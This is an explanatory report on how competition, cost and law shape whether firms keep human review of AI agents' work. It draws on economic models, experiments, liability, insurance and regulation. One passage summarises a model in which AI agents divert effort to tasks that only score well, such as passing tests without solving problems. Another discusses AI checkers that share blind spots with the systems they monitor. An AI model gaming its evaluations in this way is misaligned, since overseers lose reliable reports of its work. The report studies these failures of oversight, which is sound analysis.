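C(B) is the cost of verification, and ℓ measures how much of the damage from unverified work the firm has to pay for. A is the amount of work its AI agents do, τ is how well they follow human intentions, and s(B) is the share of their work that the budget verifies. When ℓ is close to zero, the second term becomes negligible and the firm spends as little as it can on verification, which makes unverified deployment "privately rational".

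To see how strong the effect is, suppose that spending $B million on verification leaves 1/(1 + B) of the work unverified, and that if none of the work were verified, it would do $100 million of harm.

| Share of harm the firm bears | Spending that costs the firm least | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 million | $10 million |
| 25% | $4 million | $20 million |
| 4% | $1 million | $50 million |
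| 1% | nothing | $100 million |

In the model, a firm that bears a quarter of the harm still buys a good deal of verification, and checking stops only if outsiders bear nearly all of the harm. A firm's best verification budget also rises with the amount of work its agents do, because more work exposes the firm to more harm, so growth in AI use does not by itself lead firms to spend less on checking.

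Firms may also underspend on verification because it produces tools and knowledge about failures that other firms can use, which gives each firm some incentive to wait for the others to pay.

### What the result rests on

The paper's core model takes the wage, the verification budget and the growth of K as given. Its first result nearly restates its assumptions. AI's share of tasks approaches 100% because K grows without limit, while human checking lags because it depends on experience, which grows slowly if at all. The model has no firms that gain or lose customers, so it doesn't derive the competitive race. It represents competition by assuming that people do less routine work as AI becomes able to do more of it. Catalini and colleagues analyze the firm's budget later, among extensions they present as sketches yet to be developed in full.

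The formula for the cost to verify also gives a very high cost when feedback is slow. If a mistaken refund takes six months to surface, the formula counts the clerk's wage for all six months, even though the clerk spent ten minutes on the refund. Catalini and colleagues defend this as the cost of being responsible for an outcome until it is known. That may be reasonable for a venture capitalist, but it probably overstates the cost of ordinary office review.

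The paper's most consequential assumption, made when it works out the budget, is that verification doesn't raise a firm's revenue. In its full profit formula, verification does raise sales, because only verified agent work adds to output. With this effect included, a firm would buy some verification even if it paid for none of the harm, as long as customers paid more for verified work. Verification therefore collapses only if outsiders bear the harm and buyers can't tell, or don't care, whether anyone checked.

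*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) lets prices respond and gets a more mixed result. In its model, AI agents divide their capacity between useful work and tasks that only score well, such as passing a test without solving the problem. When agents divert capacity to those tasks, firms' demand for workers drops, and wages fall until everyone is employed again. Useful AI work then becomes more profitable at the margin, which gives the agents a reason to return to it, since they also care about the firm's profit. But diversion also raises the risk of a loss that hits every firm, and that risk makes useful work less rewarding.

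Prices also complicate the case for more verification, because if all firms verify more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which offsets part of the benefit. Pinter finds that extra spending on verification doesn't necessarily make people better off, but that a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can. This supports the worry about harm to outsiders but doesn't imply that firms always check too little. Pinter's model produces little diversion when it uses values that AI models suggested, but such values are weak evidence about real firms.

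### Fewer juniors, fewer future reviewers

Competition may also reduce the supply of people who are able to review. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". People learn to judge work by doing it, often as juniors on routine tasks, and those are the tasks AI takes over first. In the model the stock of experience changes each year by

routine work + simulated practice − d × S,

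where d is the rate at which experience fades or retires. The stock settles at (routine work + simulated practice) / d. If AI halves routine work and nobody pays for practice in its place, experience eventually halves and every check costs twice as much. At 5% a year, the stock would be halfway to its new level after about 14 years. A single firm has little reason to prevent this, because it would pay to train juniors whom its rivals could later hire.

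The direction of the effect depends on wages. Catalini and colleagues also consider the case in which experts' pay rises faster than their experience. More experienced reviewers then work faster but still cost more per check, so a loss of experience would make checking cheaper unless scarcity raised the remaining reviewers' pay.

Senior reviewers may also undermine their own position, because every correction they make can become training data for the next model. The paper treats this as another threat to oversight, but the same corrections could train better automated checkers, which would ease the bottleneck while making human reviewers easier to replace.

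In Gan's model, the shortage of senior evaluators begins only when the smaller group of juniors would have reached seniority. Some early evidence is consistent with AI reducing junior employment. Gan cites payroll data in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations fell 16% relative to other workers after late 2022, and résumé data in which junior employment fell about 9% at firms hiring people to integrate generative AI. But another study Gan cites finds that the apparent effect of AI on hiring shrinks substantially after controlling for remote work, and Gan's own test of entry-age employment found no effect. Employment has grown more slowly in white-collar occupations that mainly produce work than in those that mainly judge it, but that pattern dates back to at least 2012. The predicted later fall in the number or quality of reviewers, which is what matters for oversight,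 remains untested.

### How chains of AI steps remove checks

A firm can lose human checks even if it doesn't want to lower its standards. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand or check AI's work on it. AI can also do several steps in a row while a person checks only the last output. In the paper's example, a data scientist has AI fetch data, analyze them and draft a report, then reads the report without checking the data or the analysis separately.

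If each attempt takes a person t minutes to prompt and check, and AI gets the steps right with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, the expected human time for the chain is

t / (q₁ × q₂ × …).

The person repeats the whole chain until the result is right. Adding a step makes failure more likely but doesn't add a check. Suppose there are two steps, each needing 10 minutes of supervision, and AI succeeds at each 90% of the time. Checking them separately takes 10/0.9 + 10/0.9, or about 22 minutes. Checking only the final result takes 10/0.81, or about 12 minutes. With two equal steps, checking only the final result is faster if AI gets each step right more than half the time.

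The order of the steps also affects how many checks a job needs. In another of their examples, each step takes 5 minutes by hand or 1 minute with AI, and AI always succeeds at the easy steps but only a tenth of the time at the hard ones. With five of each, the job takes 30 minutes if easy and hard steps alternate, because each easy step needs its own check. If the easy steps all come first, one check covers them and the job takes 26 minutes. A firm can therefore gain by grouping the AI steps together, much as factories rearranged machines once each had its own motor, but this grouping also removes checks.

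The change can come suddenly. Demirer and colleagues describe a two-step process in which a skilled worker does the hard first step and a less skilled one supervises AI on the second. When a general index of AI quality passes about 0.77 out of 1, it becomes cheapest to have AI do both steps and the less skilled worker check only the final result. AI then completes both steps correctly on only about 16% of attempts, but the firm still saves money by removing the skilled worker because retries are cheap and the model assumes that the remaining worker recognizes every failure.

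In practice, an early mistake can be hard to see in a finished report. If the final reviewer in the two-step chain catches 60% of errors in the last step but only 20% of errors from the earlier step, about 12% of the outputs the reviewer accepts are wrong, compared with about 8% if a reviewer who catches 60% checks each step separately. The single final review still takes half the human time. Whether the time saved justifies the extra errors depends on what an error costs, and a firm that assumes the final check is perfect will not notice that it is accepting more errors.

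There is better evidence that AI tasks cluster together than that human checks disappear. Demirer and colleagues combined about 18,000 tasks in a US occupational database with records of which tasks people gave to Anthropic's Claude. AI tasks were next to one another more often than chance would predict. When the researchers compared similar tasks across occupations, AI was 4 or 5 percentage points more likely to perform a task if it also performed an adjacent one. But a language model supplied the order of the tasks, and the analysis grouped work that AI did alone with work that people did alongside it. The data do not show whether a person checked the steps in between.

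Some of the effort saved by removing approvals also shifts to other tasks. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that somebody still has to decide beforehand what an agent may do, keep enough evidence to detect problems, validate the result and repair any damage. A firm that counts only the approvals it no longer needs will overestimate its savings.

### Whether verification must stay expensive

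Review can get faster even if people read no faster. Some answers, such as mathematical proofs, are much easier to check than to find, and Catalini and colleagues accept that AI is safe to use for these even if nobody understands how it reached the answer. Tools can also speed up checks by showing the source of each figure or what an agent changed. If such tools cut review in the earlier example from 2 hours to 30 minutes, the job takes 1.3 hours and goes 7.7 times as fast, with every item still reviewed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a study in which people engaged more with checking when it took less effort, so better tools may make review better as well as faster.

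*Beyond Code Generation* predicts that firms will automate the gathering of evidence about low-risk changes and save human attention for high-risk ones, since they are unlikely to hire reviewers without limit. Firms would then do fewer human checks but keep those that prevent the most harm.

Higher output can cancel these gains. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that more accurate AI lowers the error rate but can also lead people to produce more with it. If the error rate halves while output quadruples, twice as many errors reach the reviewers. The paper proposes capping the amount of work that enters review in each period at what the responsible people can handle. A conference or public agency could impose such a cap on everyone who submits work. But a firm that capped its own output would give up the extra sales that make skipping review attractive, and its rivals could take them.

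### AI that checks AI

The obvious way to avoid slow human review is to have a second AI model check the work. In Catalini and colleagues' economic model, firms use whichever checker is cheaper, and the cost of AI checking falls toward zero as computing power grows. But the AI checker may make the same mistakes as the system it checks.

Suppose an AI agent gets 5% of cases wrong, and a second model that checks its work misses a fifth of errors in tests. If the checker's misses are unrelated to the causes of the agent's errors, 1% of cases get through with an error. If the two share a blind spot and the checker misses four fifths of the agent's actual errors, 4% get through. The firm would still believe the figure was 1% unless people examined a sample. Catalini and colleagues represent this with a penalty for shared errors, which they assume is large but don't measure. The penalty should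 vary with how different the two systems are and what evidence the checker uses.

A model that runs the code or repeats the calculation gets outside evidence about its answer, while one that only rereads the answer has little to go on besides its own judgment. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) proposes that AI check scientific claims the first way, by rerunning experiments and varying their random starting points, because human reviewers cannot keep up with the number of claims. Such checks need something to run, and a refund decision or a legal memo offers less to test. *Flow-by-Flow* also notes that a person who remains accountable for the output must still verify the AI's verification.

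The forecast that firms will remove human checks does not depend on AI checking badly. If AI checks well, firms have even more reason to remove the human reviewer, and outsiders may be no worse off. Blind spots shared between AI systems matter to the further claim that removing people will let more errors through.

### Whether buyers can see the difference

Buyers will pay more for reviewed work only if they can recognize it. In the earlier example, a job costs $280 with full review and $80 without. If the reviewed version is worth $450 to a buyer and the unreviewed one $200, and buyers can tell them apart and pay what each is worth, a seller earns $170 on a reviewed job and $120 on an unreviewed one. Sellers then have a reason to keep review even though it makes the job cost three and a half times as much.

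If buyers can't tell which sellers review their work and half of them do, buyers will pay at most the average value, $325. A seller who reviews then earns $45, while one who doesn't earns $245. As sellers stop reviewing, the average value falls, and once fewer than 32% still review, the price no longer covers the $280 cost of supplying reviewed work. Review disappears even though buyers would have paid for it. Economists call this a lemons market, after George Akerlof's analysis of used cars, and Catalini and colleagues expect one for AI work as automation becomes widely available.

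AI may make the problem worse by removing a signal of quality. A long, polished report used to suggest that someone competent had spent time on it. *The Verification Bottleneck* models this in research, where the effort of producing work helps to screen for quality, and reducing that effort makes it easier for weaker researchers to imitate stronger ones. The same could happen to consultants' reports or legal drafts. Sellers can respond with audits, guarantees or records of who checked what, and Catalini and colleagues expect buyers to pay a premium for such proof if it is credible.

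How quickly errors come to light probably matters most. Customers of a refund desk notice when the money doesn't arrive, and a business that buys the same service every week can compare results. But a client may not learn for years that a tax opinion was wrong, and someone harmed by a badly screened loan application is not the buyer. Firms also use much AI work internally instead of selling it. Their managers are then in the buyer's position, and they face the same difficulty if the hours saved appear in this quarter's figures and the errors don't.

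## The case that many human checks should go

A firm may have good reason to remove a human check even if no rival forces it to. The reviewer may catch few errors, overrule correct decisions, or take so long that the decision comes too late. People who hold this view see taking humans out of some decisions as the reorganization that makes AI profitable, much as rearranging the factory floor made electric motors profitable.

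### Decisions that don't need a person

Paul Cheek, who lectures at MIT's business school, argues in *‘No One Works Here’ urges firms to replace human bottlenecks* (2026) that the companies most likely to fall behind are those that keep a person in the loop for decisions a machine could already have made. The article is an excerpt from his book *No One Works Here*, and its main example is automatic emergency braking. At 100 km/h, a driver who takes a second and a half to react travels about 42 meters before touching the brake, so waiting for human approval would defeat the purpose.

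Cheek limits the argument to decisions that don't need a person, such as price changes, supply routes and customer queries, where the delay is mostly spent waiting for a meeting. People should keep the decisions where delegating to AI could do damage even with guardrails, Cheek argues. In the 1983 film *WarGames*, officers propose giving a computer control of nuclear missiles because the people in the silos hesitated to launch them, and Cheek calls that logic terrifying.

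Cheek also expects a "reliability tax", an early period when a firm spends longer auditing an agent's output than it would have spent doing the work itself. Cheek expects the winners to be the firms that push through this period to "trust-based autonomy".

The argument rests on examples, and automatic braking is an unusually favorable one. The system does one thing, engineers can test whether the car stops in time, and no person could do the job fast enough. Most price changes, by contrast, can wait ten minutes for a human check. The audits may also show that the agent errs too often, and then it would be a mistake to go ahead without human checks. Some of Cheek's targets are layers of management that slow down human decisions. A firm can remove those and still have a person decide, as many firms did when they adopted computers.

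### When review makes decisions worse

The break-even rule for review assumes that the reviewer never spoils a correct draft. Let h be the share of correct items that the reviewer wrongly changes, and suppose each such mistake costs the firm as much as one of the AI's errors. Review then pays when

c < (p × d − (1 − p) × h) × L.

A reviewer whose skill stays the same can go from useful to harmful as the AI improves. Suppose the clerk at the refund desk catches 60% of the agent's errors but also spoils 2% of its correct drafts. If the agent errs in 5% of cases, the clerk removes 3 errors per hundred drafts and adds 1.9. If it errs in 1%, the clerk removes 0.6 and adds about 2, so the shop would be better off without the review even if it were free. With these numbers, review reduces errors only while the agent's error rate is above about 3.2%.

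In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for this effect in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together, and the researchers drew 370 comparisons from them. They report the results in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

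| Performance of people and AI together | Difference (g) |
|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| … on tasks that involve choosing among options | −0.27 |
| … on tasks that involve creating content | +0.19 (not clearly different from zero) |
| … where people alone beat AI alone | +0.46 |
| … where AI alone beat people alone | −0.54 |

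One of the experiments used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone again 73%, and the two together 90%. The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, so a firm can't tell from the AI's accuracy alone whether adding a reviewer will help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

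More than 95% of the systems left the final decision to a person who had seen the AI's suggestion, which is close to how a human checkpoint works. But most of them used older predictive software, so the results may not apply to today's language models.

Studies of newer systems show a similar pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, and it shrinks to −0.20 without eight outliers. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, many of the models in it are probably well behind current ones.

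*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written diagnostic cases. Physicians with a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points more than the physicians without it. *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 trial with 70 clinicians, tested a more careful arrangement. The clinician and the AI each made a diagnosis, and the AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 82% or 85%, depending on who went first, against 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the combined scores. The better design closed much of the gap between clinicians using AI and the AI alone, but there was still no sign that the clinicians improved on the AI.

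Human revision can still improve AI writing. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, a study from a single hospital, health professionals rated the medical validity of texts about end-of-life care. An estimated 85% of ratings were 4 or higher for AI drafts that physicians had revised, compared with 65% for physicians' own texts and 53% for unrevised AI drafts. In these studies, people added the most when they could improve a draft and the least when they had to decide whether to accept a verdict from a system that was better than them at the task.

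### Oversight that legitimizes a flawed system

A weak check can also do harm by making people comfortable with a system they would otherwise reject. Ben Green, a University of Michigan researcher, makes this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), a survey of 41 such policies. Green finds that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies require, so the policies legitimize flawed algorithms without correcting them.

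One of Green's cases is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's supreme court ruled in 2016 that judges could consider a commercial risk score in sentencing, partly because they remain free to disregard it. That freedom protects a defendant only if judges can recognize a bad score, and the company kept secret how it calculated the scores.

A firm can make the same mistake. Suppose managers would never let an agent with a 10% error rate act by itself, but they approve it because they assume a reviewer will catch nine errors in ten. They expect 1 error per 100 decisions, but if the reviewer catches only four errors in ten, they get 6. When something goes wrong, the blame also tends to fall on the front-line reviewer instead of those who chose the system. The Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021) quotes Green giving companies and policymakers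 the same warning.

Green proposes conditions on using an algorithm instead of simply removing the reviewer. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and the public would then have to approve it. Even if Cheek and Green agreed that a check was useless, Cheek would let the agent act alone, while Green might not use the agent at all. The choice depends on how much harm the agent does unchecked, and a firm that has always relied on a reviewer may never have measured that.

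### How many people stay

Even if AI can do a task without people, the cheapest arrangement may still include some. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, treat automation as a matter of degree. A firm chooses an accuracy level a for its AI system, and its total cost is

[(1 − δ) + δ × (1 − r(a))] × labor cost + κ(a).

Here δ is the share of the task that AI could take over, r(a) is the fraction of that share it actually takes over at accuracy a, and κ(a) is the cost of building and running the system. Each further gain in accuracy takes more data and computing power than the last, so κ rises steeply. The firm stops improving accuracy when the next gain would cost more than the labor it saves.

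To estimate r, the model measures how much uncertainty the AI removes. If an animal could belong to any of 500 equally likely species, the uncertainty is ln 500, or about 6.2. An AI system that narrows the list to five reduces the uncertainty to ln 5, or about 1.6, a drop of 74%. If the task requires perfect accuracy, the model counts this as saving 74% of the labor. That may overstate the savings, because a person who suspects that the right species isn't among the five has to start again.

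Suppose a task costs $100,000 a year in labor, AI could in principle do all of it, and a system that automates a share r of the task costs $4,000 / (1 − r) a year.

| Share automated | Remaining labor | Total cost if one firm pays for the system | Total cost per firm if 100 firms share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $50,000 | $58,000 | $50,080 |
| 80% | $20,000 | $40,000 | $20,200 |
| 95% | $5,000 | $85,000 | $5,800 |
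| 98% | $2,000 | $202,000 | $4,000 |

A firm that pays for its own system does best by automating 80% of the work and keeping people for the rest. If a hundred firms share the cost, each does best by automating 98%.

Li and colleagues apply the model to 420 visual tasks, such as screening baggage, and find an even stronger effect of scale. If each firm builds its own system, full automation is cheapest for 2.4% of this work, measured by pay, and partial automation is cheapest for another 8.4%. The remaining 89.2% isn't worth automating. If one system serves the whole economy, the share worth fully automating rises to 95.8%. If each industry group shares a system, AI does an average of 93.4% of the visual work in partly automated tasks.

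Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the long-run outcome, but their numbers support this mainly for firms that build their own systems. Vendors sell the same language model to many customers, which is closer to the case where many firms share one system. If the results for shared systems carry over, human work on any one task would fall from a hundred hours to perhaps seven.

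Demirer and colleagues give another reason to expect few human checks. In their model, giving a person a step in the middle of a chain of AI steps breaks the chain and creates an extra checkpoint, so a firm may leave the step to AI even if a person would do it better.

Neither result shows how much checking a firm should do. In Li and colleagues' model, the remaining workers finish what the AI leaves undone, and nobody audits what the AI has finished. The required accuracy is the typical accuracy of today's workers, and all errors count the same, however large the loss they cause. Li and colleagues leave error-sensitive payoffs to future work, so their model omits L, the loss per error on which the case for review depends.

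### What could replace a checkpoint

Safeguards other than human approval can prevent errors, catch them sooner or make them cheaper, often at much lower cost per decision.

The shop can automatically block any refund larger than the price the customer paid. Before it switches to a new version of the agent, it can also test that version on 500 old cases with known answers. These automated tests cost almost nothing per case but find only the kinds of error that somebody thought to test for.

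In a staged release, a new version starts with a small share of the cases. Suppose the shop handles 10,000 refunds a day, a new version gets 10% wrong, and staff take two days to notice. A full release would produce 2,000 wrong refunds, while a release to 1% of customers would produce 20. A flaw that affects one case in 10,000 would probably not show up in a trial that small.

A human check is worth less when the action can be reversed. If the shop holds each payment for a few days, it can cancel some of the mistaken ones. Suppose this cuts the loss per error from $2,000 to $500. Even at a 5% error rate, a review that costs $40 then saves only $15. The delay does little good, however, if nobody notices the mistake in time.

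Firms can estimate how often an agent errs by checking a random sample of its work, as factories did with their products. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, recommend planting known errors as well, to measure how many the reviewers catch. In a 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a model from another developer rechecked a separate 30. That model found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes, but with only 30 papers rechecked, nearly 10% of the rest could still contain such errors.

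*Review by exception.* Firms can have people review only the cases in which the AI has low confidence. Suppose an agent has high confidence in 90% of its drafts, of which 1% are wrong, and low confidence in the other 10%, of which 30% are wrong. If each error costs $2,000, a clerk who catches 60% of errors saves an average of $12 per high-confidence draft reviewed and $360 per low-confidence one. Reviewing only the low-confidence drafts takes a tenth of the work and still catches 77% of the errors that a full review would. According to Li and colleagues, an earlier theoretical study by Agarwal and others found little further benefit from also showing reviewers the AI's prediction, because reviewers tend to give it too little weight and to try less hard when it looks confident.

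Breast screening provides the best evidence that fewer human checks can be safe. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, AI scored each mammogram for risk, and a second radiologist read only the high-risk ones. Cancers found between screenings, often because the screening missed them, occurred at a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without (HealthDay, 2026), which establishes that the new procedure was no worse. Interim results had shown 44% less reading work (ecancer). The hospitals removed a large share of their human checks without a loss of safety, but a radiologist still read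 every mammogram.

### What averages hide

Several of these safeguards depend on software detecting its own mistakes. Margondai and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which language models stated 80 to 100% confidence whether or not they were right. With confidence scores like these, review by exception would send the wrong cases to people. A second AI model may also miss the mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that even models from different developers can make similar errors.

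Rare, severe errors are harder to deal with. If one refund in 100 goes wrong and costs $2,000, the expected loss is $20 per refund. If one decision in 10,000 goes wrong and costs $1 million, the expected loss is $100 per decision, even though the agent is right 99.99% of the time. A firm would need about 30,000 decisions without such an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 10,000, and a desk that handles 80 decisions a day would take 375 working days to handle that many. The experiments on human review mostly measure average performance and provide little evidence about such errors.

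Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis in which an AI agent's chance of success falls exponentially as tasks get longer. If that holds, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing an eight-hour task would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about seven minutes or less. An agent's success on some long tasks is therefore a poor reason to stop checking its work on them.

A human reviewer may approve thousands of harmless cases and then miss the one that matters. A fixed limit on what the AI agent can do may protect better. If the agent needs a clerk's approval to refund more than $3,000, it can't issue a $1 million refund on its own, and the clerk reviews only the few large refunds.

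An average can also hide who bears the errors. Suppose a clerk gets 4% of decisions wrong for every kind of customer. An agent that replaces the clerk gets 1% wrong for nine tenths of customers and 11% for the rest, perhaps because they write in a language it handles poorly. The overall error rate halves to 2%, but the smaller group's rate nearly triples. A random sample of 200 decisions would include about 20 from that group, with about two errors among them, too few to raise an alarm. To detect this, the firm has to sample the group separately, which it will do only if it suspects a problem.

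Green discusses this issue in connection with facial recognition in Detroit, where police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in 2020 for a theft he had not committed. The software had produced a false match, and the people who handled it before the arrest did not stop the mistake. A human check can fail the same people the software fails, so keeping one does not replace measuring errors for each group.

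### When removing a check is an improvement

Removing a human check is an improvement if the check cost more than all the harm it prevented, including harm to outsiders, or if another safeguard now prevents that harm at lower cost. The firm also needs to be able to notice if conditions change and to bring the reviewer back.

Erosion of oversight is harmful when the lost protection was worth more than the wages saved. That is likely if the firm relied on a good overall average, a lack of complaints or a vendor's benchmark score, since none of these measures what the reviewer was catching. It is also likely if the reviewer caught little only because the firm allowed no time to read the drafts. In that case, giving each reviewer fewer or different drafts may fix the problem.

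A firm can often find out by experiment whether it needs a human check, as the Swedish hospitals did. The refund desk could send half of its drafts through the clerk, let the agent decide the rest, and have someone else examine the outcomes of both. If the agent working alone errs in 1% of cases and the clerk would cut that to 0.4%, the shop needs about 3,000 drafts in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At eighty drafts a day, that takes about 75 working days.

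## The case that firms will keep human checks or restore them

The shop can learn from such an experiment how many errors its clerk prevents, but not what each error costs. People who expect firms to keep or restore human checks think this cost (L in the break-even rule) is larger than it looks to a manager deciding to drop a check. A wrong decision can lead to a lawsuit or a regulator's penalty, and customers who notice it may leave. The argument holds even if firms don't care about outsiders, as long as enough of the harm falls on the firm itself, and soon enough for managers to connect it with the missing check.

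### What liability adds to the cost of an error

A firm can be held responsible for its software's mistakes. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misled. The tribunal held the airline responsible for the information on its own website.

AI-related lawsuits also rose 978% between 2021 and 2025, and 137% in 2025 alone, according to a study by the insurance broker Gallagher cited in Insurance Journal (2026). But patent claims made up 11.9% of the cases and copyright claims 11.2%, and many of these concern how developers built a system. Someone checking the system's output could do little to prevent such suits, so the totals overstate the growth in liability for unchecked errors.

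In the refund desk example, a review costs $40 and catches 60% of errors, the agent errs in 1% of cases, and each error costs the shop $2,000 and outsiders $8,000. The shop keeps the clerk who does the reviews only if its own loss per error exceeds $40 / (0.01 × 0.6), or about $6,667. Liability would therefore have to add more than about $4,667 per error to the shop's existing loss. Whether liability adds that much depends on how often the people the shop harms recover their losses.

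| Share of outsiders' losses that the shop has to repay | Shop's loss per error | Loss avoided per $40 review |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $2,000 | $12 |
| 12.5% | $3,000 | $18 |
| 60% | $6,800 | $41 |
| 100% | $10,000 | $60 |

A 60% rate of successful claims is plausible if the harm is large and obvious. But if half of the injured customers notice the error, half of those trace it to the shop, and half of those make a successful claim, the rate is 12.5%. Someone wrongly denied a loan by a faulty system may never learn why, and few people would hire a lawyer to recover a $30 loss. Courts could compensate for the missing claims with larger awards, but at a 12.5% rate, the shop would have to pay about $37,000 per successful claim for an $8,000 injury before keeping the clerk made financial sense.

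A firm may also hope that someone else will pay. Rosanes describes the likely dispute, in which a business blames the developer of its AI agent and the developer replies that the business set the agent up badly or gave it too much access. And no firm can pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does least to deter firms from risking the largest harms.

### Laws that require a person

Legislators can require human checks even where removing them would save firms money. The broadest attempt is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems and was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A regulation that came into force six days earlier postponed it to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those inside products, as Cooley and Leaseurope report. The delay covers some of the decisions that affect people most, since the stand-alone group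 includes AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

When Article 14 does apply, it will leave firms considerable discretion over how to comply. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that it does not specify how well overseers must understand a system. The article mainly requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Outside remote biometric identification, it does not require a person to approve each decision. A firm could probably comply by having someone monitor the system with the power to stop it.

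American states have gone further in one field, health insurance. A California law, SB 1120, was an early model. It bars insurers from denying coverage solely on the basis of AI, as InsuranceNewsNet's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* explains. Several states passed similar laws in 2026, and some ask much more of the reviewer than others:

- Under Georgia's SB 444, coverage decisions cannot rest solely on AI or other software from 1 January 2027, according to Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026*.
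- Under Colorado's HB26-1139, an insurer cannot refuse treatment as medically unnecessary on AI output alone. A licensed clinician or another competent professional must review the case, as the Colorado General Assembly (2026) summarizes the act.
- Under Washington's SB 5395, in force since 11 June 2026, only a licensed physician or health professional may issue such a refusal, and the reviewer must evaluate the specific clinical issues, as National Law Review reports.
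- Utah's SB 319 applies from 1 January 2027. It requires professionals to reach their own medical judgment, separate from the AI's recommendation, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

These laws mainly target refusals, so an insurer can still let software approve claims. They put the reviewer where the insurer has least reason to pay for one, because wrongly refusing a treatment saves it money unless the patient appeals, whereas wrongly approving one loses money. In the break-even rule, L can even be negative for a wrongful refusal, in which case better calculations would not lead the insurer to keep the check.

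US bank regulators have left more to the firms. On 17 April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced their guidance on model risk, the risk that a bank loses money because a model is wrong or misused. The new guidance mainly addresses banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC said it excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Even for the models it covers, the FDIC said that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", as quoted in Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026).

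Regulators can still object when a bank's poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaches of other laws (KPMG, 2026). The guidance also tells banks to use their own risk management to choose controls for the tools it leaves out, according to Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*. The agencies plan to request information about generative and agentic AI. For now, a bank that lets an AI agent act without human approval does not breach this guidance, so any pressure to keep a human reviewer has to come from elsewhere.

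### Whether insurers make firms pay for errors

Insurance can weaken a firm's reason to check. Suppose the refund agent errs in 5% of cases and the shop has a policy that pays $1,500 of each $2,000 error. A $40 review prevents $60 of losses, but it saves the insurer $45 and the shop only $15, so the shop drops the clerk. If the insurer excludes AI errors, the shop bears the full loss and keeps the clerk. The shop also keeps the clerk if the insurer passes on its $45 as a lower premium for firms that review, but the insurer must be able to verify that they do.

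Many current policies neither exclude AI errors nor charge for them. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report by a company that certifies and insures AI agents and a group of outside experts, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may sit in ordinary policies that don't mention the technology. The report's abstract describes the risk as "largely unpriced". The company gains if firms buy specialist cover, as Rosanes notes, but other work also finds that older policies leave cover for AI unclear. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions: 14 products that openly cover some AI risks, six older types of policy that may or may not cover them, and six actual or expected exclusions. The comparison relies mostly on public materials such as product pages, so it shows what insurers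 advertise, which may not match what they would pay.

Exclusions are becoming easier for insurers to add. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has produced three optional exclusions for generative AI, dated January 2026. They remove cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a definition of generative AI broad enough to include any system that can create text or code. But the exclusions matter little for most office work, because a mistaken refund or a wrong figure in a report costs money without injuring anyone or damaging property.

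A broader exclusion from the insurer Berkley would matter more. It applies to policies covering professional mistakes and company directors' liability, and it excludes losses from almost any use of AI, including losses from a policyholder's failure to recognize AI content from a third party. Insurance Journal could not establish in July 2026 how many insurers had adopted Verisk's exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expected insurers to quickly adopt some kind of AI exclusion but thought some would charge extra for the risk instead.

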